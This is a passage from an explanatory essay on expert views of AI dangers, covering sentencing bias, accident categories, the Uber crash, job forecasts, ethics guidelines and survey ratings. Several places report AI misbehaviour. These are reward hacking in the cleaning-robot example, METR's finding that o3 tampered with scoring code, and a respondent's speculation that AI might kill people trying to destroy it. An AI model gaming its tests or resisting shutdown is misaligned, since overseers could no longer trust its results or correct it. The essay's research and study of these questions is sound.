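If two groups have the same *x* and the same *y*, the equation has only one solution for *p*, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect program, which gives every non-reoffender 0 and every reoffender 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all the standards at once requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

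The proof also applies to human judges, so courts would still face the choice if they scrapped the software. It does not settle which standard they should prefer. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's. The defendant's complaint is serious if a high score can keep people in jail, because equally reliable scores do not help someone who is wrongly jailed.

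The base rates may be unfair. Researchers could check COMPAS's predictions only against arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, some of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that difference.

### Five ways to cause an accident

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, studied harm that designers neither intend nor expect. They thought that much public discussion of accidents had concentrated on superintelligent machines and become too speculative, so they used the example of an office cleaning robot. It could go wrong in five ways:

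- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and its instructions mention only cleaning.
- Reward hacking: it earns points for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Poor oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and its owners can't check every decision.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
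- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in an office and behaves dangerously in a factory.

In the first two cases, the designers gave the robot the wrong goal. Better learning wouldn't help, and a more capable robot might find more ways to exploit the mistake. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can happen even when the goal is right, because the robot has too little information about its surroundings.

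The obvious remedies have their own problems. If designers penalise the robot for any change to the room, it may try to stop people from moving the furniture. They could instead penalise it for having too much influence, but influence is hard to measure. Amodei and colleagues considered a measure based on how precisely a machine can control its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts as very little influence, because it can only be pressed or not pressed.

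*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used these categories to explain the risks of much more capable systems. Reward hacking has also become a practical problem. In 2025 the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sometimes tampered with the code that scored or timed its work on programming tests.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

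| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and waits for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
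| 0.02 | The human operator takes the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also limited how hard it could brake. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to lessen the impact. Uber had turned off Volvo's own emergency braking as well, so the operator was the main protection in an emergency.

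The operator was looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

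The crash resembles distributional shift, since the car encountered a situation its software was not prepared for. But the delay and the missing emergency brake were people's choices rather than mistakes the machine had learned, and those people relied on one bored employee to make up for them. Amodei and colleagues' categories are useful for finding faults in a program, but they hardly cover a company's decision to test an unfinished program on public roads.

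Self-driving cars have since become much safer. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, estimated that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The estimate is Waymo's own and applies only to the places where its cars operate, but it makes the Uber crash look more like a failure of Uber's methods than a sign that the technology could not be made safe.

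### Power cuts and market crashes

Experts also worried that software could fail on a much larger scale, for example by cutting off a region's electricity or crashing a stock market. Amodei and colleagues thought programs that controlled industrial processes were more dangerous than those that only gave advice, because people might not be able to correct the programs' mistakes in time.

Such failures had already happened with ordinary software. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio electricity company's control room. The operators did not realise that power lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power. On 6 May 2010 an automated program sold a huge number of financial contracts without regard to their price. Other programs reacted by trading rapidly with one another, and US share prices plunged, then mostly recovered within about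 half an hour.

Machine learning could make such an event harder to stop, because its decisions are harder to predict and explain. If many traders bought similar programs, they might all sell at once. No regional power cut or market crash is publicly known to have started this way. The closest recent parallel, though not an AI failure, is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024. One error did that much damage because many organisations depended on the same software.

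### Which jobs experts thought machines could do

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the most famous forecast about jobs, which was that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation within about two decades. They and other specialists judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, and a machine learning program then extended their judgements to 702. The forecast therefore depended heavily on a few people's opinions about the original 70.

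For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked a much larger group whether each of the same 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. The survey ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017 and included links to descriptions of the work. On average, the 200 AI researchers considered 31 of the occupations at risk, the 101 robotics experts 29, and the 473 non-experts 36.5. The non-experts' average was almost the same as the 37 that the Oxford specialists had chosen.

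The experts were less alarmed than the public, though they still expected machines to threaten over 40% of the occupations on the list. They also tended to expect HLMI later than the public did. But Walsh recruited the non-experts through an online article about a computer's victory at poker, which also discussed Frey and Osborne's forecast, so some of the gap may have come from what they had just read. The results can't be converted into a share of jobs, because some occupations employ far more people than others.

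In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked about tasks instead of occupations. In summer 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences in Stockholm and Prague and received 164 complete answers. They defined "human tasks" as all the tasks people were currently paid to do. Asking about tasks allowed for partial automation, in which a program might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

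The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. Attendees of the Prague conference on human-level AI expected faster progress than the other respondents.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that the estimates for the present and the next ten years varied too much to be very useful as precise forecasts. About a quarter of the experts also gave at least one event expected within the next few years a probability of 0% or 100%, which careful forecasters rarely do.

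Both surveys covered what machines could do, but not whether employers would use them, what new work would appear or how many people would lose their jobs. The results are therefore not predictions of unemployment. In 2018, US unemployment was around 4%, even though these respondents thought AI could already do a fifth of all paid tasks.

### Employment by 2026

Earlier predictions of mass unemployment had failed. *More than programming?* (2023) cites a March 1964 memo which warned that technology would soon put huge numbers of people out of work, but unemployment in most countries was historically low when the paper appeared. The paper also repeats the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers with horses. Horses had kept their work throughout the industrial revolution and might have seemed safe in 1900, but engines then replaced them.

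Evidence from the first years of ChatGPT was mostly reassuring. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish workers' use of chatbots with official records of their pay and hours, and found no significant effect on either, even in occupations well suited to the technology.

Young Americans may be worse off. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This is possibly because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so a change may hurt people looking for a first job long before it affects the national unemployment rate. Higher interest rates and a slump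 in technology hiring after the pandemic may also explain some of the decline.

The kind of work AI has affected has been more surprising than the amount. Frey and Osborne named creativity as one of the main barriers to automation, and Walsh gave taxi and truck drivers as examples of people who would need new skills. By 2026 AI could write, draw and program, while most taxis and trucks still had human drivers.

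## Which dangers did experts name when they were given no list?

In 2018 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts to describe life with AI in 2030 in their own words. The most common worry was that people would lose control over their own lives. In the same period companies, governments and campaigners published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, most often calling for transparency, fairness and the avoidance of harm. Catastrophe caused by future machines rarely came up in the experts' answers or the guidelines, although some of the people involved took it seriously.

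### How Pew and Elon University found their experts

For *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018) invited over 10,000 people to fill in a web form between 4 July and 6 August 2018. The canvass was the tenth in a series about the future of the internet, so they started with participants in their earlier studies and people who had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s. They then added AI researchers, executives, officials, academics and campaigners, and encouraged everyone to pass the link on. About half of the 979 people who answered the questions on AI chose to remain anonymous.

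Many of the participants were not AI specialists. Of the 519 who described themselves, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists, 13% futurists or consultants, and only 8% technology developers or administrators. About 70% lived in North America. The participants included Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, and the chief financial officer of Netflix.

### The question about 2030

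Participants first read that people would probably depend even more on networked AI by 2030, and that some analysts expected mostly good results while others expected widespread difficulties. They were then asked to choose between two predictions. One was that AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them", so that most people would be better off most of the time. The other was that AI would "lessen human autonomy and agency" so much that most people would not be better off than in 2018. Among respondents, 63% said most people would be better off and 37% said they would not. Another 25 people chose neither, and the percentages appear to exclude them.

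Not all of the 37% predicted that life would get worse, because "not better off" also describes a life much like that of 2018. Both predictions could also be partly true. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, was confident that AI would both improve people's abilities and reduce their autonomy. He thought the overall result would depend on whether companies kept unchecked control of the algorithms.

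On the form, participants were then asked to explain their choice and describe their hopes and fears. Most had worries, whichever prediction they had chosen. Erik Brynjolfsson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an optimist who thought AI could nearly eliminate world poverty and greatly reduce disease. But he warned that people could use AI to concentrate wealth and build "even more horrifying weapons".

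### Five groups of worries

Anderson and colleagues sorted the most common concerns into five groups:

- **Human agency:** people leave decisions to software they don't understand and lose control over their lives.
- **Data abuse:** companies and governments collect and use personal data for profit or power.
- **Job loss:** automation widens economic divides and leads to social upheaval.
- **Dependence lock-in:** people who rely on machines become less able to think, act and deal with others without them.
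- **Mayhem:** autonomous weapons, cybercrime and propaganda kill people or destabilise societies.

Baratunde Thurston, a writer and former director of digital at the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, gave an everyday example of losing agency. He expected algorithms to choose people's breakfasts, exercise and routes to work, probably in whatever way made the most money for the service's provider. "We won't be more autonomous; we will be more automated," he wrote. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, which supports an open internet, worried about who would own the technology. He expected AI to concentrate wealth and power in "a few big monopolies based on the U.S. and China" and to leave most people worse off.

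Anderson and colleagues add that "a few" respondents feared the destruction of humanity. One was Robert Epstein, a psychologist who had helped found a chatbot competition. He thought AI systems would probably be sentient in some way by 2030 and might kill people if humans tried to destroy them. His date now looks much too early, since nobody has shown that any AI system is sentient.

The wording of the question probably influenced this ranking. Participants had just read about a loss of "autonomy and agency", which may explain why many of them wrote about it. The form also suggested examples from work, family life, health care and education, which may have led people away from war and disasters. The question asked about 2030, so participants who expected a catastrophe decades later had little reason to mention it.

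The ranking also depended on how Anderson and colleagues sorted the answers. Discrimination had no category of its own, though several participants mentioned it. Andrew McLaughlin, a former head of public policy at Google, warned of "hidden discrimination" in insurance, hiring and the assessment of workers. If the researchers had put such answers in their own category, bias might have looked like one of the main worries.

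Experts in the canvass also named the loss of human skills, which was not on the 13-item list used in the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. There is now some evidence of this danger in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

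### Why the canvass can't measure how common a worry was

There is no complete list of experts on the future of AI, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. More than nine in ten of the people Anderson and colleagues invited did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually worried or enthusiastic. Sharing the survey link made this problem worse. If a privacy campaigner sent it to ten colleagues, answers about privacy would become more common even though no expert had changed their mind.

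Even with a perfect sample, the answers would have been incomplete, because people don't write down everything they believe. A participant who wrote three paragraphs about surveillance might also have feared autonomous weapons. The number of people who mentioned a danger therefore measures what came to mind, and is probably lower than the number who would have called it serious if asked.

These problems matter much less for identifying the range of worries, because a single clear answer can show that somebody held a view and why. Anderson and colleagues called their canvass "nonscientific" and warned that the results apply only to the people who took part, so it would be a mistake to say that 63% of AI experts were optimistic in 2018.

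### Later canvasses

Pew and Elon University asked similar questions in later years. In a canvass published in 2021, 68% of 602 respondents expected that most AI systems in 2030 would not follow ethical principles focused mainly on the public good. In another, published in 2023, 56% of 540 respondents expected that the AI systems of 2035 would not be designed to let people easily control most of the decisions that affect them. These respondents answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

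The questions were too different to show whether experts became more pessimistic after 2018. Someone could expect companies to ignore the public good and still expect most people to be better off, as often happens with profitable inventions. The participants also changed from one canvass to the next.

In 2025 Elon University published a canvass of about 300 experts on how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035. More expected harm than benefit for nine of the traits, including the ability to think deeply and the sense of agency. They expected mostly good effects on curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The worries about agency and dependence came up again, though this time the organisers had listed the traits.

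### What 84 guidelines had in common

Organisations that published AI principles also chose for themselves which concerns to include. By 2019 there were so many of these documents that researchers had begun comparing them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for guidelines using four web pages of collected links, a series of Google searches and the references in the documents they found. They collected 84 documents, including the Asilomar principles, three AI Now reports and the Malicious Use report. Nearly nine in ten were published after 2016.

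One researcher labelled every relevant passage, producing 3,457 labels, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these into 11 principles. The final version, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What the authors typically wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclosure of how systems work and use data |
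| Justice and fairness | 68 | Less bias and discrimination |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety and security |
| Responsibility | 60 | Clear rules about who is liable |
| Privacy | 47 | Protection of personal data |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Benefits for customers or for everyone |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent and choice |
| Trust | 28 | Reliable systems and developers |
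| Sustainability | 14 | Less damage to the environment |
| Dignity | 13 | Respect for human rights |
| Solidarity | 6 | Support for people who lose their jobs |

Readers have to infer from a principle which danger its writers feared. Transparency, for example, is usually a means of preventing something else, such as an unfair decision that nobody can explain or challenge. In the guidelines, "harm" mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. Some guidelines also mentioned cyberwarfare and malicious hacking.

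Groups that used the same word could also disagree about what to do. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to want outside audits to make AI more transparent, while companies preferred technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues also found conflicts between principles. For example, a developer who wants to make a face recognition program fairer may need many more pictures of people with dark skin, but collecting them may invade those people's privacy.

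The guidelines also did not represent world opinion. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but none came from an African or South American country. The researchers included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and their collection contained none from China. IBM, Intel and Microsoft each counted twice because they had two documents on the list.

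### Hagendorff's shorter list

Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen took a narrower approach in the 2019 version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. He searched academic databases and Google, then selected 21 guidelines that he considered comprehensive and internationally important. He left out most national documents but kept major ones from the European Union, the United States and China. He also left out most company policies, except a few well known from media coverage, such as Google's.

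Hagendorff counted an issue only if a document had at least a paragraph on it, unless the whole document consisted of brief statements. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 documents, and transparency, safety and the common good each appeared in 15. His 2020 version covers 22 guidelines, and the results are much the same. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* gives the 2020 figures as 82% for privacy and for fairness, and 77% for accountability.

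The two studies agree fairly well on the main themes, but the exact shares depend on the researchers' choices. Privacy appeared in 81% of Hagendorff's guidelines but only 56% of Jobin and colleagues', probably because Hagendorff chose broad documents, while their larger collection included narrow ones, such as a statement on AI in radiology. Hagendorff also counted each document equally regardless of length, though Microsoft's list had 75 words and one of the guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE had over 108,000.

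### Dangers the guidelines left out

Only seven of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed covered military uses, arms races and other dual uses of AI. Eight covered the future of employment. Hardly any dealt with political abuses such as automated propaganda and deepfakes, though Brundage and colleagues had discussed these at length.

Only *AI Now Report 2018* covered what Hagendorff called hidden costs, such as the energy AI uses and the low-paid workers who label its training data. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. These figures include data centres that do other work, but the agency named AI as the main cause of the expected growth.

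Hagendorff also claimed that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats or a malevolent machine with general intelligence, which overstates how rare the subject was. One of the Asilomar principles is about such risks, and OpenAI's charter is mainly about the safe development of machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Both documents were on his list, and both were short enough for brief statements to count as discussion.

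He argued that this was because people with a background in computer science had written most of the guidelines, and "real" experts mostly found the idea of such machines absurd. But many leading AI researchers had signed the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) also asked 98 AI researchers about this in 2019. Forty-two per cent agreed that a potential existential threat to humanity was a relevant issue in AI research and development, compared with 83% for oppression and discrimination and 82% for economic inequality.

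The 98 researchers were volunteers recruited mainly through mailing lists, so the percentages are rough. Calling an issue relevant is also much weaker than calling it likely or urgent. But if the true figure was anywhere near 42%, the main reason so few guidelines covered the issue can't be that people thought the idea was absurd.

### Why authors may leave out a danger they take seriously

Writers may leave out a danger because they think it is outside their job, as Brundage and colleagues did with accidents and mass unemployment. A hospital's guideline will contain little about missiles for the same reason. Governments also often deal with weapons separately. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

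Hagendorff found nothing about military use in DeepMind's principles, but the company and its founders had publicly opposed autonomous weapons. Someone who read only the principles would have badly underestimated how much the company's leaders cared about military use.

Many authors also write about problems they know how to reduce. Hagendorff noticed that developers already had technical tools for the most popular issues, such as software that checks a program for bias. A company can tell its engineers to run such a check before releasing a product. It is much harder to write useful instructions for preventing an arms race or controlling a machine that nobody knows how to build.

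Commercial interests can also influence what guidelines say. Jobin and colleagues found that companies wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness and bias. Discrimination can be illegal, so a company may prefer a word that sounds more like a technical fault. Hagendorff argued that companies published guidelines partly to persuade lawmakers that new laws were unnecessary. A company with that aim would have little reason to draw attention to dangers that only governments could control. He also noted that none of the guidelines raised the issue of industry-funded research, though many of the organisations behind them paid for such research or were paid to do it.

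Committees also have to compromise. If half the members think a danger is urgent and the other half think it is science fiction, the easiest solution is to leave it out, and the published text then gives no sign that anyone raised it. The European Commission's expert group argued over long-term concerns of this kind.

Hagendorff also suggested that the guidelines concentrated on rules and technical solutions, rather than on care and social relationships, partly because only 37% of their named authors were women. The evidence for this is weak, because only ten of the documents had authors he could count, and the three that best fitted his theory were all reports from the same organisation, AI Now.

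Including a danger doesn't prove much concern either, because a company can publish a principle without changing what it does. Hagendorff cites an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers considered 11 ethical problems at work. Some first saw a large computing association's code of ethics, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others'.

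### How the two sets of concerns compare

The Pew responses and the guidelines describe concerns in different ways, so any comparison is approximate. The table matches each of Pew's five groups with the closest subjects in the guidelines.

| Concern in the Pew canvass | Jobin and colleagues (of 84) | Hagendorff (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency | Freedom and autonomy: 34 | Human autonomy: 7 |
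| Data abuse | Privacy: 47 | Privacy: 17 |
| Job loss | Solidarity: 6 | Future of employment: 8 |
| Dependence lock-in | No separate principle | No separate issue |
| Mayhem | Part of non-maleficence: 60 | Military and dual use: 7 |

Both groups worried about personal data. They differed most on human agency, which the Pew participants mentioned most but which appeared in only a minority of the guidelines. The wording of Pew's question explains some of this difference. The kind of writing may explain more. People describing daily life in 2030 naturally think about what living then would be like, while people writing guidelines think about what developers should do. Developers can protect customers' data, but they have no obvious way to keep people from losing skills such as map reading.

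Bias, by contrast, was among the most common subjects in the guidelines but did not get its own group in the canvass. By 2018 researchers had measured bias in real products, and companies could be sued for it, so it was an obvious subject for a set of rules. People imagining life 12 years ahead may have thought less about it because it was already happening.

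## How did experts rank the dangers on a fixed list?

The machine learning researchers in the 2019 survey gave their highest ratings to bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles and the failure of critical systems, and their lowest to competition between the United States and China. Unlike the Pew canvass and the ethical guidelines, these ratings show how much support each worry had. But most of the averages were too close for their exact order to mean much, and the wording of the items probably affected the results. In newer surveys, AI researchers have been most concerned about false information.

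### Who took part

Zhang and colleagues contacted researchers who had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They also contacted people who had answered the 2016 survey. The questions took about 17 minutes to answer, and one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card.

The two papers about the survey give different response rates. In the paper on governance, Zhang and colleagues divide 524 respondents by the 3,030 people contacted, which gives 17%. *Forecasting AI Progress* divides the same 524 by 2,652, the number of authors from the 2018 conferences, which gives 20%. It counts the 352 people from the 2016 survey separately, and 84 of them (24%) replied. The two groups add up to 3,004 people, not 3,030, and it is unclear whether the 84 are among the 524. The discrepancy makes little difference to the results, because on either count about four in five of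 the people contacted did not answer.

Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on 446 of the people who didn't reply to see how they differed from the respondents. The respondents were more junior. A third were PhD students, compared with a fifth of those who didn't reply, and the respondents' average h-index was 14 rather than 20. (A researcher with an h-index of 14 has written 14 papers with at least 14 citations each.) Men made up 91% of the respondents and 89% of the people who didn't reply, so the gender imbalance came from the field more than from who chose to answer.

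In a 2022 summary, Zhang and colleagues suggested that future surveys include AI ethicists and social scientists. This would help with a list like theirs, which has several items about courts, employers or treaties.

### The question and the ratings

Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for technology companies and governments "to carefully manage" each issue over the next ten years. Respondents moved a slider from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important), where 2 meant "somewhat important". The survey software showed each person five of the 13 issues, picked at random. The 430 people who answered this part gave 2,150 ratings, between 147 and 179 for each issue.

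Showing each respondent only five of the 13 issues kept the survey short. Because the issues were chosen at random, the people who rated surveillance were much like the people who rated cyberattacks. No respondent rated all 13, so the ranking comes from comparing average ratings given by different sets of people.

Americans had rated the same issues a year earlier. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) describes a survey of 2,000 adults that the polling company YouGov ran for them from 6 to 14 June 2018. Each American also rated five of the 13 issues from 0 to 3.

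| Issue | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 | +0.06 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 | +0.02 |
| Critical systems failure | 2.57 | 2.47 | +0.10 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 | -0.07 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 | -0.03 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 | -0.11 |
| Digital manipulation | 2.47 | 2.53 | -0.06 |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 | -0.07 |
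| Cyberattacks | 2.40 | 2.59 | -0.19 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 | -0.20 |
| Technological unemployment | 2.27 | 2.50 | -0.23 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 | -0.36 |
| US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 | -0.75 |

Digital manipulation here means using AI to spread fake and harmful content online. The researchers rated 12 of the 13 issues above "somewhat important". The public rated all 13 above that level, and its highest-rated and lowest-rated issues were only 0.15 points apart.

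### How much of the order is reliable

A different group of researchers would have given slightly different averages. The standard error, which measures how much an average would typically vary from group to group, was between 0.05 and 0.07 for the researchers on every issue.

Bias in criminal justice, for example, leads autonomous weapons by 0.12 points. The standard errors of the two averages are 0.05 and 0.06, so the standard error of the difference is about

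√(0.05² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.08

An approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the difference, from -0.03 to 0.27. It includes zero, so the survey does not establish that researchers thought biased courts more important than autonomous weapons. Biased courts scored 0.24 points higher than value alignment, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.39, which is better evidence of a real difference. These intervals are rough because some people rated both issues, and they account only for chance, not for the possibility that people who ignored the survey had different views.

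Picking out pairs from the table also risks chance findings. Thirteen issues make 78 pairs, so around four pairs would probably appear to differ at this level even if researchers thought all the issues equally important. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this when they compared autonomous vehicles with each of the other issues. (The caption of their table gives critical systems failure as the basis of the comparison, but the numbers fit only autonomous vehicles.) Four issues still scored clearly lower than autonomous vehicles: value alignment, technological unemployment, bias in hiring and US-China competition.

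The survey supports sorting the issues into nine near the top, three that researchers thought somewhat less important, and US-China competition well below the rest. Criminal justice ranked first, but it scored only 0.01 higher than autonomous vehicles, which is too small a gap to conclude that researchers considered it the most serious danger of AI.

### How the wording affected the ratings

The two items about bias are the best comparison on the list because their wording was almost the same. Respondents rated the importance of ensuring "fairness and transparency" in AI used in criminal justice or in hiring. Criminal justice was rated 0.41 points higher, a difference far too large to be chance. The likely reason is that a biased score can help keep someone in jail, while a biased hiring program can deny an applicant a job but they may find another elsewhere. The American public rated the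 two items almost equally.

Other items are harder to compare because they name a remedy as well as a danger. The item on autonomous weapons, for example, was about developing treaties to prevent their misuse. A researcher who greatly feared these weapons might have rated it low because they expected Russia and the United States to ignore any treaty, or because they wanted to ban the weapons altogether, not just their misuse. This may partly explain why autonomous weapons ranked only in the middle of the list, although most respondents strongly opposed work on them.

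The item on unemployment was about guaranteeing "a good standard of living" to people who lose their jobs to automation, so its rating combines a forecast about technology with an opinion about welfare. Someone could support the guarantee as a matter of fairness while expecting few job losses, or object to its cost while expecting many.

Value alignment had the opposite problem of being too broad. Respondents rated the importance of making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". It is hard to see why anyone would oppose that goal, which includes making self-driving cars safe and sentencing programs fair. Researchers nevertheless rated it below both of those issues. Some may have preferred a concrete problem to a vague one, or associated the phrase with superintelligent machines they thought were far off. Most of them wanted safety research to have a higher priority,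 so the low rating doesn't mean they opposed it.

No item on the list mentioned human extinction. The closest were value alignment and critical systems failure. The examples given for systems failure were a regional power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash, and people would recover from either. Researchers who most feared a machine escaping human control had no clear way to express that fear, so the ratings can't show how researchers ranked that danger against the others.

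### Why nearly everything was important

Respondents didn't have to choose between problems, so they could rate all of them very important, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. This left little room to show that one problem was much worse than the rest. Someone who gave data privacy a 3, the highest rating, could only give cyberattacks a 3 as well, even if cyberattacks worried them ten times as much.

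Averages also don't show how opinions were distributed. An issue would average 2.5 if half the respondents gave it a 3 and half gave it a 2, but also if five-sixths gave it a 3 and one-sixth gave it a 0. In the second case, a sizeable minority of the field would think the problem didn't matter at all.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey shows how much a question's context matters. Before the Americans saw the 13 AI issues, they judged the likelihood and impact of some of 15 global risks, including water shortages, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. They rated harmful consequences of AI among the less likely and less damaging risks over the next ten years. They then rated every AI issue about halfway between "somewhat" and "very" important. A list of only AI problems doesn't show how those problems compare with a war or a drought.

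Ratings also differed more between people than between issues, whose scores could be as close as 2.5 and 2.6. About 85% of Americans older than 73 called each AI issue very important, compared with about 40% of those younger than 38.

### Importance and probability

Respondents had to give each issue a single importance rating that combined how likely it was with how bad it would be. The researchers gave no separate estimates of probability for these issues, but the public did, because Zhang and Dafoe first asked them how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years. Of those asked about data privacy, 56% put the chance at 60% or more, compared with 38% of those asked about bias in criminal justice.

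Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave systems failure the lowest average rating, 2.47, compared with 2.55 for value alignment. Yet the description of systems failure they read mentioned accidents that could kill at least a tenth of all humans, while the description of value alignment mentioned only that AI systems might physically harm people or otherwise go against their users' values. Since the death of a tenth of humanity would obviously be worse, Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people had given less weight to disasters they thought unlikely.

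That explanation would also fit the researchers' much higher ranking of systems failure, which came third on their list. They read about power cuts and market crashes, which had already happened with ordinary software, rather than deaths on a scale that no accident has ever caused. They may have ranked the danger higher because this milder example was easier to believe. Expertise could also explain the difference, since people who build machine learning systems know how often they fail.

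A low rating for a catastrophic danger is therefore ambiguous. The expert who gave it may think the danger would be mild, or that it would be dreadful but is very unlikely. Experts with these two views would disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

### Where researchers and the public differed

The public and the researchers both had data privacy, surveillance and autonomous vehicles among their top five issues. The public's other two were cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, while the researchers' were criminal justice and systems failure. Researchers rated unemployment, value alignment and hiring bias clearly lower than the public did. Their slightly higher ratings for criminal justice and autonomous vehicles could easily be due to chance.

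The two surveys covered the same subjects in different words, so their results are less directly comparable than the table suggests. The researchers saw a single line for each issue. The public read a paragraph that explained the problem and often said that "some worry" about it, then answered the two questions about likelihood before rating its importance. On weapons, the public considered a ban, while the researchers considered treaties against misuse.

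The wording differed most on China, where the gap was also widest. Researchers rated the importance of "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI". The public's version was about preventing an arms race, and its paragraph warned of extreme dangers, military systems that neither country could control, and a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. Many researchers might have rated that version higher. Zhang and colleagues offered another explanation, that researchers believed in the danger but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help.

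Another part of the survey partly supports this suggestion. Researchers rated their trust in various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, again from 0 to 3. Scientific associations averaged 2.12, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Technology companies averaged 0.98, the US government 0.94 and the Chinese government 0.38. But distrust of governments would also have lowered the ratings for surveillance and weapons treaties, so it can't fully explain why only one issue was rated so low.

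Governments have since paid far more attention to this rivalry than the researchers' rating suggested. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The list was therefore a poor guide to what policymakers would do. The researchers may still have been right about the danger, because governments may concentrate on the wrong problem, and some of their measures may make the competition more dangerous.

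Age and education may also account for some of the gap between researchers and the public. Young Americans and those with degrees in computer science or engineering gave lower ratings across AI issues. The average researcher in the 2019 survey had finished their first degree around 2009 and was probably in their early thirties. Comparing researchers with other people of the same age and education would better show the effect of their expertise.

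### Differences among the researchers

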